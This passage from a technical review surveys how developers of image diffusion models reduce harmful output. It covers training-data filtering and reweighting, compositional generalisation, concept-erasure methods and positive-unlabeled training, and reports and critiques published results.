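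That objective also included terms besides the denoising loss. Two were perceptual losses, which compare images using features that separately trained networks extract. Another trained the model's internal features to resemble those of a separately trained network. None of these terms targets harmful content, but they all take the objective further from a bound on likelihood. The filtered images also weren't the only influence on the clean model, because the separate networks and the text encoder had learned from other data.

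The experiment therefore shows that the composition of the data affects harmful output under one typical training recipe. It is reasonable to attribute this effect to likelihood training, and the theory supports doing so, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### Early filtering at OpenAI

OpenAI encountered the side effects of filtering when it built DALL·E 2, an image model released in 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. Staff then labelled images the classifiers had flagged, to reduce false alarms. They also searched the dataset for images similar to known misses, to find other harmful images the classifiers had missed.

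OpenAI set its filters to catch as many harmful images as possible, because it could teach a model something later more easily than it could make the model forget. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the deleted images didn't violate OpenAI's policy. The company also trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on unfiltered data and another on filtered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the version trained on filtered data generally produced less of it.

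The filtered model also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered version had produced some women. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent, but "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI changed how much each remaining image counted in the training loss. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats but three-quarters of the dogs. Only a third of the remaining images show dogs, but doubling the loss on each of them restores the balance. For real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and used

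weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an 80 percent probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, the image counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because a perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter deletes and give all the others the same weight, so the reweighting would have no effect. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

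However, reweighting can partly work against the filter. A harmful image that the filter missed probably resembles many that it deleted, so the second classifier would tend to give it a high weight. OpenAI doesn't report whether this made harmful output more common.

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more data for training and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

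### What developers disclose now

Black Forest Labs concentrates its filtering on sexual material. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) states that the company removes several categories of nude and pornographic images from its training data, along with known images of child sexual abuse, which it removes with help from the non-profit Internet Watch Foundation. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that OpenAI also removes abuse images from its training data so that its models do not learn to produce them.

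Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 models with public parameters, released between October 2022 and early 2026. On their prompts, the overall rate of unsafe images rose by about 6 points a year. Images of self-harm became more common, while nudity stayed level. Filtering that focuses on sexual content may explain this pattern, but newer models also produce more realistic images, which could raise the unsafe rate without any change in filtering. Most developers don't publish the data needed to separate the two causes.

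The European Union now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these contain little about filtering. The summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), reports more than a billion safety-filtered images, including some generated by the company's earlier models. On removing illegal content, it mentions only preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and refers readers to a company policy. It gives no error rates or number of deleted images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* refers readers to the underlying language model's documentation for its data processing.

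Published safety tests usually measure several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that OpenAI uses safety classifiers on its training data. In a test of the full system with adversarial prompts, the main model returned a safe image for 77.0 percent of prompts, the moderation system blocked 21.9 percent, and an unsafe image got through for 1.09 percent. The moderation system blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and only 10.4 percent produced a safe image. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on moderation for sexual content, even though it also filters the training data. These figures don't show what the model would have produced without moderation, because moderation can stop a request before the model draws anything.

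Developers have few ways to correct a filter after training. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) argues that filtering works only for overtly harmful content, such as pornography, and that retraining a model to fix a problem found later is extremely expensive. Black Forest Labs instead fine-tunes its filtered models to suppress certain concepts. In tests by Cinder, an outside company, this reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The tests covered only child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who hadn't consented. Some prompts asked for features that were each permissible but would together form a prohibited image. The reduction implies that the filtered models could still produce some images that human reviewers classed as potentially illegal.

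## How harmful images can arise from harmless training images

If a filter removed every harmful image from the training set, a model that minimised the denoising loss exactly would never produce one, because it would only copy its training images. Real models generate new images, and some of these can be harmful even if no training image was. The loss has little influence on what the new images show.

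### Why the exact optimum only copies

At each noise level, the best estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to the noisy image. For example, suppose there are only two training images, and the noisy image lies two-fifths of the way from the first to the second. If the noise has a standard deviation of half the distance between them, the first image gets 60 percent of the weight and the second gets 40 percent, so the estimate is a blend. If the standard deviation is a tenth of that distance, the first image gets more than 99.99 percent. As the noise falls, the estimate approaches a single training image, and generation ends at that image.

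*Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss* (Lin and Yang, 2024) describes this optimum as a spike on each training image. Collecting more images moves the spikes closer together but never fills the gaps. A network with enough capacity would learn the spikes, but practical networks smooth them out and so give some probability to images outside the training set.

The change from copying to generalising isn't always smooth. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on rendered scenes containing one to ten spheres. With 2,000 training images, the models copied almost everything and nearly always drew the requested number. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise the images but hadn't yet learned to count, so accuracy dropped sharply before recovering at 100,000.

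### Where the probability goes

Likelihood training penalises a model only slightly for moving a little probability away from its training images, and the penalty is the same whether the new images show teapots or violence. According to Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, maximum likelihood measures how much probability leaves the training data, but not where it goes. In their account, the network's architecture determines where it goes, and regularisation (any measure that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely) limits how much leaves.

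Models trained on the same images can behave very differently on cases those images don't cover. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained the same network ten times on arrows rotated by 45 to 315 degrees, changing only the random seed. All ten versions drew the trained angles with 100 percent accuracy. At angles outside that range, four had an average error below 2 degrees, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees, and three failed badly near 0 degrees, the angle furthest from the training data. Replacing the transformer with a U-Net, an older network design, reduced accuracy on the unseen angles from an average of 68 percent to 11 percent, though the U-Net also drew every trained angle correctly.

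*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) finds that the scale of a network's starting parameters also affects whether it generalises to new combinations. Lin and Yang instead changed the loss, arguing that squared error makes a network fill gaps in the training data with pixel-by-pixel blends, such as a face with four eyes. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to match internal features of an earlier copy of itself, its FID without guidance improved from 29.6 to 24.4. Images generated from the same starting noise kept much the same content and layout. They conclude that the loss changed only how the model generalises. This is plausible but not certain, because the best estimate under a feature-based loss needn't be the average image, so the new loss may also have changed the optimum.

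### Composition and the blue circle

A diffusion model can respond to prompts its training images don't cover by combining parts of different images. For example, a model trained only on red circles and blue squares may draw a blue circle when a prompt asks for one. No training image shows a blue circle, so the loss doesn't determine what the model draws. It will probably draw a blue circle if it represents colour and shape separately, but if it has tied blue to squares, it may draw a blue square, and nothing in the training data would correct the error.

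*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) was an early controlled study of this. Its 5,000 images varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), giving eight combinations. The researchers trained a diffusion model on four: large red circles, and the three combinations that differ from these in one property. Around the 20th pass through the data, the model learned to draw the unseen combinations that differ from a trained one in only one property. Around the 40th, it suddenly learned to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every trained combination in at least two properties.

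Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplying the success rates for the individual properties. A correct image needs all three properties, so if each is right half the time, independently of the others, an eighth of images are correct. If each is right 90 percent of the time, 73 percent are. The ability to draw a combination can therefore appear quickly after slow progress on its parts.

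The results also depended on which combinations were in the training data. If the only small objects in the data were triangles, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on some of the missing combinations didn't fix this, and it sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned.

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that about ten images of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour, while learning to change shape took more. They suggest that a filter needn't be perfect if it leaves fewer harmful images than the number needed for learning. But a filter can miss far more than ten harmful images in a web collection, and a dataset of circles and triangles can't establish the threshold for real photographs.

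### When composition succeeds

More recent experiments find that the variety of combinations in the data matters more than the number of images. Sethi and colleagues trained models from scratch on simple shapes, with a program to check each property of the output. They left out some combinations but made sure that every single value, such as each colour, appeared somewhere in training. The table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations when the training data covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of all combinations:

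| Properties combined | Property checked | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and shape | Colour | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

The last row partly reflects the scoring, because the program treated touching objects as one in most of these images. In another test on colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. Covering more combinations raised accuracy even though each had fewer examples, while extra examples of the same combinations gave no consistent benefit. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks that recognise images rather than generate them.

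Scenes with several objects are harder to generate correctly. Jeong and colleagues arranged pairs of properties in ten-by-ten grids and removed up to 80 percent of the combinations from training. The more combinations they removed, the less accurate the models were on the missing ones. The models handled colours best, the number of objects next best, and spatial relations worst. When asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, they often drew only one. Stable Diffusion 3 has a related weakness. It scores above 80 percent on a standard benchmark's single-object tasks but often below 50 percent on its multi-object tasks.

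The type of model and the quality of the labels also affect composition. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion models with MaskGIT, which builds images by choosing codes from a fixed list. The diffusion models composed unseen combinations well, but MaskGIT did poorly. A version of MaskGIT that predicts continuous values closed most of the gap, although both versions train by maximising a likelihood. This is further evidence that a likelihood objective alone doesn't determine how a model generalises. Diffusion models also composed less reliably when the researchers hid each property from the training labels 10 percent of the time. Web captions omit far more than that, though a large and varied dataset may compensate.

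A model may be able to make a combination even when prompting for it fails. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) start from a single reference image of a combination not seen in training. They use the model's scores to find related density peaks, then merge these into a new target for guidance. On coloured digits and faces, this worked better than using the reference image alone or the nearest training class.

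All of these datasets are much simpler than the world a commercial model has to depict. Experiments on them show that diffusion models can combine learned properties in new ways, and that success depends heavily on which properties are involved and how many of their combinations were in the training data.

### What this implies for harmful images

To generate some harmful images, a model must have learned specific visual details, such as what a wound looks like. Other harmful images consist of harmless parts, and only the combination or context makes them harmful. Deleting flagged images removes the most direct source of those visual details but leaves the harmless parts in the dataset. Filtering should therefore reduce the first kind of harmful image more than the second.

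The results of Friedrich and colleagues for individual categories partly fit this prediction. Removing the flagged images cut nudity in the output by 40 percent and sexual content by 25 percent, but violence by only 9 percent. Across their seven main models, the rates of nudity and sexual content rose with the harmful share of the training data (a rank correlation of 0.96 for each). They found no significant correlation for hate or self-harm, which they regard as dependent on context.

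Weapons fit the prediction less well. Filtering reduced them by only 22 percent even though they have a distinctive appearance, perhaps because the model learned what they look like from images that the safety policy allows. Nudity also counts against the prediction, because 60 percent of it remained after the filter had removed every flagged example.

The results for hate and self-harm neither support nor contradict the prediction, because the filter had so few of these images to remove. The category labels also describe how LlavaGuard classified an image, not what the prompt asked for. In a test of 4,000 prompts on a slightly less trained clean model, 68 self-harm prompts produced an unsafe image. In the full test of 10,000 prompts, LlavaGuard classified only 23 of the clean model's images as self-harm, so it must have put most of the unsafe images from self-harm prompts into other categories.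 A better test of the prediction would compare unsafe rates by prompt category before and after filtering.

### Four explanations of the residual unsafe rate

Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining unsafe rate to composition. Missed harmful images, the text encoder and classifier errors could also contribute. The evidence is better for some of these four explanations than for others.

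In a direct test of missed images using datasets of equal size, the four-classifier filter lowered the residual rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Missed images are therefore probably a small part of the explanation.

There is also direct evidence for the text encoder's effect. Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP on the filtered data lowered the unsafe rate by 35 to 49 percent, depending on which of four classifiers was used. This isn't evidence against composition, because the image network still has to draw what the encoded request describes. If SafeCLIP encodes requests for harmful content less precisely, the output becomes safer even though the image network may be just as able to combine harmless parts into harmful images.

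The evidence on classifier error is indirect, because Friedrich and colleagues compared four classifiers with one another but reported no human labels for the generated images. False alarms are rare on harmless prompts, but adversarial prompts probably produce more borderline images, on which several classifiers may make the same mistake. All four classifiers flagged a substantial share of the clean model's images. False alarms are unlikely to account for all of these, but how many they account for is unknown.

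Composition is inferred because it is the explanation that remains after the other tests. Friedrich and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful images combined parts of harmless training images, or remove any such parts to see whether the rate of harmful images fell. The experiments with shapes and colours make composition plausible, since a network that can recombine harmless properties has nothing built in to stop it when the result is harmful. They also suggest that composition should work better for changing an attribute than for arranging several objects precisely.

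Two of the study's results weaken the inference. If composition depends on how many combinations a model has seen, a larger harmless dataset should raise the residual rate. But under the strictest filter, the rate was almost the same for the small dataset as for one nearly nine times as large. This doesn't rule composition out, because the smaller dataset may already have covered the combinations that matter. The types of prompt that still produced unsafe images are also not the ones composition would most obviously predict. Of the 609 prompts in the smaller test that produced an unsafe image, 154 asked for nudity, more than in any other category, and only 34 asked for hateful content.

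Researchers could test composition without using harmful material. They could choose a harmless combination as a stand-in, remove every photograph that shows it, and vary how often its parts appear with other things. If the model still drew the combination on request, and did so more often when the remaining images were more varied, composition would be the likely cause. Human reviewers could check the results, which would remove classifier error from the comparison.

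## Training a model to give harmful examples low likelihood

Once a developer has deleted the harmful images, the denoising loss gives the network no signal about what to avoid. A developer who keeps some could use them as negative examples and train the model to give them low likelihood. The most direct way of doing this tends to ruin the model, so researchers have tried changing what the model is trained to generate for harmful prompts, or limiting how much the training objective rewards poor performance on harmful images.

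### Raising the loss on harmful images

The obvious repair is to minimise

average loss on harmless images − w × average loss on harmful images,

where w is a positive weight. A higher loss means a lower ELBO, so the second term should make harmful images less likely. But a squared error has no upper limit. The network can always increase it by outputting larger numbers, and each increase lowers the total. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, point out that the loss on harmful images then diverges to infinity and leaves the network with meaningless parameters.

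A smaller w doesn't prevent this. Take a noisy image that could have come from either a harmless or a harmful original. Let n be the best estimate of the noise if the original was harmless, and s the best estimate if it was harmful. If these two cases have weights a and b in the loss (with w included in b), the network's estimate e should minimise

a‖e − n‖² − b‖e − s‖².

When a is larger than b, the best estimate is n + b/(a − b) × (n − s), which is the harmless estimate n pushed away from the harmful estimate s, much as in guidance. The push grows without limit as b approaches a, and when b is larger than a, there is no best estimate. At low noise, a noisy image close to a harmful original almost certainly came from that original, so a is nearly zero and b is larger than a for any positive w.

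A network with unlimited capacity could produce these extreme outputs only near harmful images. But real networks use the same parameters for all images, so the training also damages their outputs for other images.

Heng and Soh (2023) also point out in *Selective Amnesia* that the ELBO can fall while the log-likelihood stays the same, because the gap between them can widen. They tried the direct method on a variational autoencoder, an older kind of image generator that also trains on an ELBO, to make it forget the handwritten digit 0. The model still drew zeros, and its other digits became much worse, even though the objective included a term to preserve them.

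A developer can stop training before the model collapses, but the model may already be badly damaged by then. Lu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise its loss on single concepts, such as an object or an artist's style. A classifier then recognised the erased concept in 0.6 percent of images made with ordinary prompts for it. But it recognised unrelated concepts in only 52 percent of the images meant to show them, compared with 70 to 75 percent after four gentler methods.

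### Substituting other images

Selective Amnesia applies to models that receive a prompt or class label. It pairs the condition to be forgotten with substitute images, which can be random pixels or pictures of something acceptable. Ordinary training then teaches the model to produce the substitutes for that condition, without any step that deliberately raises the loss.

Heng and Soh prove that training a model on substitute images lowers the likelihood of the original images. If the model first matched the distribution of the originals exactly, no other distribution could give them a higher average log-likelihood, so learning a different distribution must lower that average. It falls by the forward KL divergence from the originals to the substitutes. If the two sets don't overlap, the fall is infinite, but the training loss stays finite because the network only learns to denoise the substitutes.

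Two other terms protect the rest of the model. One is the penalty

λ × sum over parameters of ½F(θ − θ*)²,

where θ* is a parameter's original value and F measures how strongly the loss depends on it. Parameters that matter most to the original model therefore change least. The other term continues ordinary training on images that the original model generated for other conditions, so the developer doesn't need the original training data.

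Heng and Soh used this method to train a CIFAR-10 model to replace aeroplanes, one of its ten classes, with random pixels. With λ at 10, the average probability that a classifier gave to "aeroplane" for images generated from that class fell from 98 to 16 percent, where chance is 10 percent. The FID of the other nine classes improved slightly, from 9.7 to 9.1, though the images became a little less varied. On STL10, a set of larger photographs, the probability fell from 99 to 2 percent, but the FID worsened from 14.5 to 18.0. The protective terms were necessary, since without the generated images the FID on CIFAR-10 rose to 126 and the model still drew recognisable aeroplanes much of the time.

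Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained to produce unidentifiable middle-aged men in place of the actor Brad Pitt. The average probability that a face detector assigned to him fell from 61 to 8 percent. Two competing methods reached lower probabilities, but one of them often produced pictures with no face.

The method was less successful with nudity. Heng and Soh paired four words for it with images of clothed people and tested the model on 4,703 prompts from I2P. The model produced much less nudity than the original, but two other methods reduced it more. Most of the prompts that still produced nudity named artistic styles or figures associated with it rather than mentioning it explicitly. Each caption has its own target in training, so changing the target for four words doesn't necessarily change it for other descriptions of the same content.

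### Redirecting the noise estimate

Concept erasure can also work without substitute images. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train a model to respond to a harmful concept as if it had received an empty prompt. Their loss is

‖noise estimate with the concept − noise estimate with an empty prompt‖²,

and only the first estimate changes to reduce it. This loss can't fall below zero, so training has a definite end point.

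The method needs no training images and uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. In each training step, the teacher partly generates an image of the concept. The student makes both noise estimates for this unfinished image, and the program adjusts the layers through which text influences the student. The teacher's parameters then move slightly toward the student's. After training, the developer keeps the teacher because this slow averaging preserves more of the original model's abilities.

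Once the model's noise estimates with and without the concept's name agree, classifier-free guidance has no difference to amplify. The model then generates the same range of images for the name as it does without a prompt, and some of those may be harmful. Even perfect training would therefore only reduce the share of harmful images for that prompt to the share the model generates without one.

To test the method on nudity, Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 images with prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". The nudity rate fell from 74 percent in the original model to 1.7 percent. When they erased 20 harmful concepts at once, the nudity rate on the same prompts was 12.6 percent, and the rate of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 24 to 5 percent. Images also matched ordinary captions slightly less well, and erasing more concepts made the match worse.

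Erasing a concept by mapping it to the empty prompt can also affect other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that erasing the English springer, a dog breed, this way made the model worse at drawing closely related concepts. Oboes and bell cotes, which the model had drawn correctly only about 60 percent of the time, were sensitive to the erasure of any concept. If this holds more widely, erasing harmful content will most damage harmless subjects that the model already draws poorly, which are often rare ones.

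### What erasure removes and what it damages

Later evaluations are less favourable than the original papers. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about 10,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts. All seven worked well on celebrities. The original model produced the named person in 63 percent of images, compared with less than 9 percent for every edited model.

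None of the methods came close to this on unsafe content. The table shows results for four of them. ESD, short for Erasing Stable Diffusion, trains the noise estimate to move away from the concept. Receler adds a small trained component to the network, and UCE calculates new values for some of the layers that process text.

| Model | Images with the unsafe content | Success on related words | FID, ordinary captions |
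|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 60.9% | 13.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 32.7% | 9.7% | 53.4 |
| ESD | 34.3% | 12.4% | 15.7 |
| Receler | 27.2% | 32.7% | 15.9 |
| UCE | 60.3% | 57.1% | 14.0 |

The third column gives the share of images that showed what the word describes, for the 100 dictionary words closest in meaning to each erased concept according to CLIP. Some of this loss may be desirable, because words close to an unsafe concept may be unsafe themselves. But erasing harmless concepts also caused losses. After erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, Selective Amnesia and ESD produced a banana in two out of ten attempts, compared with eight out of ten for the original model.

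Selective Amnesia did the most damage to ordinary images, despite the terms meant to protect them. It also needed more than 476 GPU-hours per concept, while the other methods took at most two and a half hours. Moon and colleagues suggest that unsafe content is hard to erase because many words relate to it.

The test prompts also affect how well erasure seems to work. The original model produced unsafe content for 65 percent of Moon and colleagues' prompts but only 34 percent of those in I2P, which many earlier papers used. After erasure with Receler, the rates were 27 and 17 percent. A low rate on I2P may therefore be partly due to prompts that often produced no unsafe images even before erasure.

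*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested six erasure methods on everyday objects, using 5,056 prompts that varied each object's size, colour and material. Before erasure, the images showed the requested object about 92 percent of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 23 to 35 percent for objects that should have disappeared and 53 to 68 percent for objects that should have remained. The methods therefore left a substantial part of the target in place and lost about a third of what they were meant to preserve.

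Erasing a broad category such as vehicles mostly failed to erase members such as cars. In six categories, members still appeared in more than 80 percent of cases. A developer would therefore need to specify harmful content in detail instead of relying on a general term. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the members one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

Erased content can often be recovered, and Lu and colleagues find that the methods most resistant to recovery tend to damage unrelated concepts more.

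Papers from 2026 report the same conflict, although most of them also propose a competing method. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a method called SAeUron reached an erasure rate of 100 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, from 25.8 to 14.1. The paper's own method had an erasure rate of 96.8 percent and a CLIP score of 24.6. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, it had the same erasure rate and lowered the score from 25.4 to 24.8. This suggests that severe damage isn't inevitable, but a CLIP score averaged over ordinary prompts could easily miss the loss of a few closely related concepts.

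*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) finds that three methods considerably degraded other concepts, even though those methods use examples of what the model should retain. Reference images can help a method cover a concept that is hard to describe in words, but *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that using them can also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

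*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs twelve erasure methods under the same conditions. For nudity, the paper reports significant trade-offs between erasure and image quality that were hidden in earlier work because the experiments differed. The software uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its base model, so these results may not carry over to current models.

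### Learning from data that still contains harmful images

Selective Amnesia and safe self-distillation depend on naming the unwanted content in a prompt. Takahashi and colleagues return to the original idea of lowering the likelihood of the images themselves, which also works for models that don't take prompts. Their method uses a large unlabeled collection that contains some harmful images, plus a smaller set of labeled harmful examples. This is called positive-unlabeled learning because only "positive" examples (here, the harmful ones) have labels.

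The first step is to limit the reward for a high loss. If ℓ is the denoising loss for an image, the method treats exp(−ℓ) as the probability that the image is harmless. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a harmless image this is simply ℓ, and for a harmful image it is

−ln(1 − exp(−ℓ)).

This quantity is about 2.35 when ℓ is 0.1, 0.46 when ℓ is 1 and 0.007 when ℓ is 5. It cannot fall below zero, so once ℓ is high, raising ℓ further barely reduces it.

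The second step deals with the harmful images hidden in the unlabeled collection, which ordinary training would teach the model to reproduce. The unlabeled data are a mixture of a harmful share h and a harmless share 1 − h, so

(1 − h) × harmless density = unlabeled density − h × harmful density.

The same subtraction works for the average loss. Suppose 100 of 1,100 unlabeled images are harmful, but we don't know which ones. The program adds up the loss on all 1,100 and subtracts 100 times the average loss on the labeled harmful images. The result estimates the total loss on the 1,000 harmless images.

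Like the direct method, the subtracted term rewards raising the loss on harmful images without limit. With unlimited data this is not a problem, because raising the loss on labelled harmful images would raise it equally on the hidden ones, and the two changes would cancel. With limited data, the network can learn to do badly on just the labelled images. The estimated loss on harmless images can then become negative, which is impossible for an average of squared errors.

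The third step corrects this by replacing a negative estimate with zero. The full objective is

h × limited loss on labelled harmful images + max{0, loss on unlabeled images − h × loss on labelled harmful images}.

In practice, whenever the estimate is negative, the program changes the parameters to raise it until it reaches zero. When Takahashi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, this correction made training diverge. They fixed this by using the absolute value of the estimate instead of the maximum, which keeps the limited loss on harmful images in every training step.

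### Results with one sensitive image in eleven

Takahashi and colleagues divided standard datasets into two groups and called one group, such as odd digits, animals or female faces, "sensitive". None of the experiments used harmful images. The unlabeled data contained one sensitive image for every ten normal ones, so h was 9.1 percent. The labeled set had as many sensitive images as the unlabeled data, from 200 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

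A model that reproduced the unlabeled data exactly would therefore have a sensitive rate of 9.1 percent. The table shows the average results of five training runs from scratch:

| Normal images | Sensitive output, ordinary training | Sensitive output, new method | FID, ordinary training | FID, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits | 9.6% | 2.2% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Odd digits | 10.0% | 2.5% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
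| CIFAR-10 vehicles | 23.8% | 15.8% | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 animals | 8.3% | 3.3% | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| STL10 vehicles | 17.6% | 5.6% | 122.8 | 120.6 |
| STL10 animals | 14.2% | 5.3% | 136.0 | 149.8 |

The new method reduced the sensitive rate in all six cases, by between a third and three-quarters. These rates come from a classifier that had to label every image as either normal or sensitive. On CIFAR-10, animals appeared far too often when they were the sensitive class, but vehicles did not when they were. The classifier may have labelled many distorted images as animals. If so, some of the 15.8 percent of images still labelled as animals would be distorted images rather than real failures to suppress animals.

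Takahashi and colleagues also tested a simpler version that uses the limited loss on labelled examples but doesn't subtract them from the unlabeled data. Its results were almost the same as those of ordinary training, with a sensitive rate between 8.2 and 24.0 percent, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the subtraction. The scale of ℓ may be one reason the simpler version helped so little. The paper's formula adds up the squared errors of all pixel values. If the program did the same, ℓ would be large even for a good estimate, and the limited loss would have almost no effect.

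The claim that the method doesn't compromise image quality is too strong. The FID rose in four of the six cases. For STL10 animals it went from 136.0 to 149.8, and for odd digits it rose by about 70 percent, though from a low starting point. The comparison images contained only the normal class, so removing sensitive images should have lowered the FID if nothing else had changed. The increase suggests that the remaining images became less realistic or less varied. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge a loss of quality but consider it extremely small. The STL10 models also learned from only 2,200 unlabeled images, and an FID above 120 is so poor that the comparison is weak evidence about how the method would affect a good image model.

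Fine-tuning gave better image quality on CIFAR-10. With vehicles as the normal class, the sensitive rate was 14.2 percent, compared with 25.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same unlabeled data, and the FID improved from 26.7 to 19.0. On faces, the method again reduced the sensitive rate but worsened the FID. For example, with female faces as the normal class, the sensitive rate fell from 9.5 to 5.8 percent while the FID rose from 30.5 to 39.1.

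A small test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used 64 images of middle-aged men and 16 of Brad Pitt as unlabeled data, and 20 more of Pitt as labeled examples. Pitt appeared in 20 percent of the generated images of middle-aged men after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 1 percent with the new method. Takahashi and colleagues give no FID for this test.

The developer also has to estimate h. On CIFAR-10 vehicles, values between 0.15 and 0.20 worked best, although the true value was 0.091. On animals, 0.2 gave the lowest sensitive rate, but FID was best when h was no higher than its true value. Too high a value subtracts more sensitive content than the data contain, which can reduce the sensitive rate further but make normal images worse.

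This choice would be harder for rare harmful content. No experiment used a share below 1 in 11, and many harmful categories are far rarer. If the true share were 1 in 100,000, a classifier's false positives could easily make it look a hundred times larger.

Takahashi and colleagues also did not compare their method with filtering, an important alternative. A developer with a few hundred labelled harmful images could use them to build a filter, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, and then train the model normally. The experiments compared the method only with ordinary training and the version without subtraction, so it is unclear whether the method works better than filtering.

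### What labelled examples cannot cover

The subtraction relies on the labelled images representing all harmful content in the unlabelled data. Takahashi and colleagues illustrate this limit with handwritten digits. If every odd digit is unwanted but the labelled examples include only 1, 3, 5 and 7, the model will still generate 9s.

The formula subtracts only the categories that have labeled examples. If a fifth of the odd digits in the unlabeled data are nines and none of the labeled examples are, the nines stay in the target at their full frequency. The formula also subtracts too much of the other four odd digits, because it assigns them the whole share h when they account for only four-fifths of it.

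Takahashi and colleagues expect a few photographs to be enough to suppress one person's face, and 200 examples worked for broad groups such as animals and female faces. Harmful content is more varied. In Friedrich and colleagues' data, a random sample of 200 flagged images would probably include no more than one image of self-harm. A developer could search for more examples of known categories, but not of a category that nobody has thought to look for.

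The method also does little to prevent a model from composing harmful images from harmless parts. If the unlabeled data contain no harmful images, h is zero, both terms involving harmful images disappear, and the objective becomes ordinary training. A developer could still set h above zero, but the subtraction would have no harmful images in the data to cancel. The labeled examples would also have to resemble combinations that the model had not yet produced.

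Most developers can't legally train on some of the worst material, such as sexual images of children, so they have no labelled images whose likelihood they could train the model to lower.

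## Changing the target with rewards, constraints or corrected sampling

Likelihood training trains a model to match a target distribution, that of its data. A developer can set a different target by multiplying the learned density by a weight that is low for harmful images, then rescaling so that the total probability is 1. If harmful images have a weight of 0.01 and harmless ones a weight of 1, the odds of a harmful image fall by a factor of 100, while the relative probabilities of harmless images stay the same. Simply raising the loss on harmful images does not define a target distribution at which training should stop.

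To reach the new target, the developer can either train the network further or leave it unchanged and correct its estimates during sampling.

### How much a penalty lowers the odds

A reward is a number that a program assigns to each generated image, for example −1 if a safety classifier flags it and 0 otherwise. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, give the usual objective for training with rewards, which is to maximise

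average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference is the model before this training. The divergence is the reverse KL, since it averages over the trained model's own images. At the optimum, the trained model's density is proportional to the reference density times exp(reward/λ).

To apply this to harm, let the reward be −r for a harmful image and 0 for any other. Suppose that a prompt produced a share g₀ of harmful images before training and produces a share g afterwards. If nothing else changes, the objective is

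−rg − λ [g ln(g/g₀) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − g₀))].

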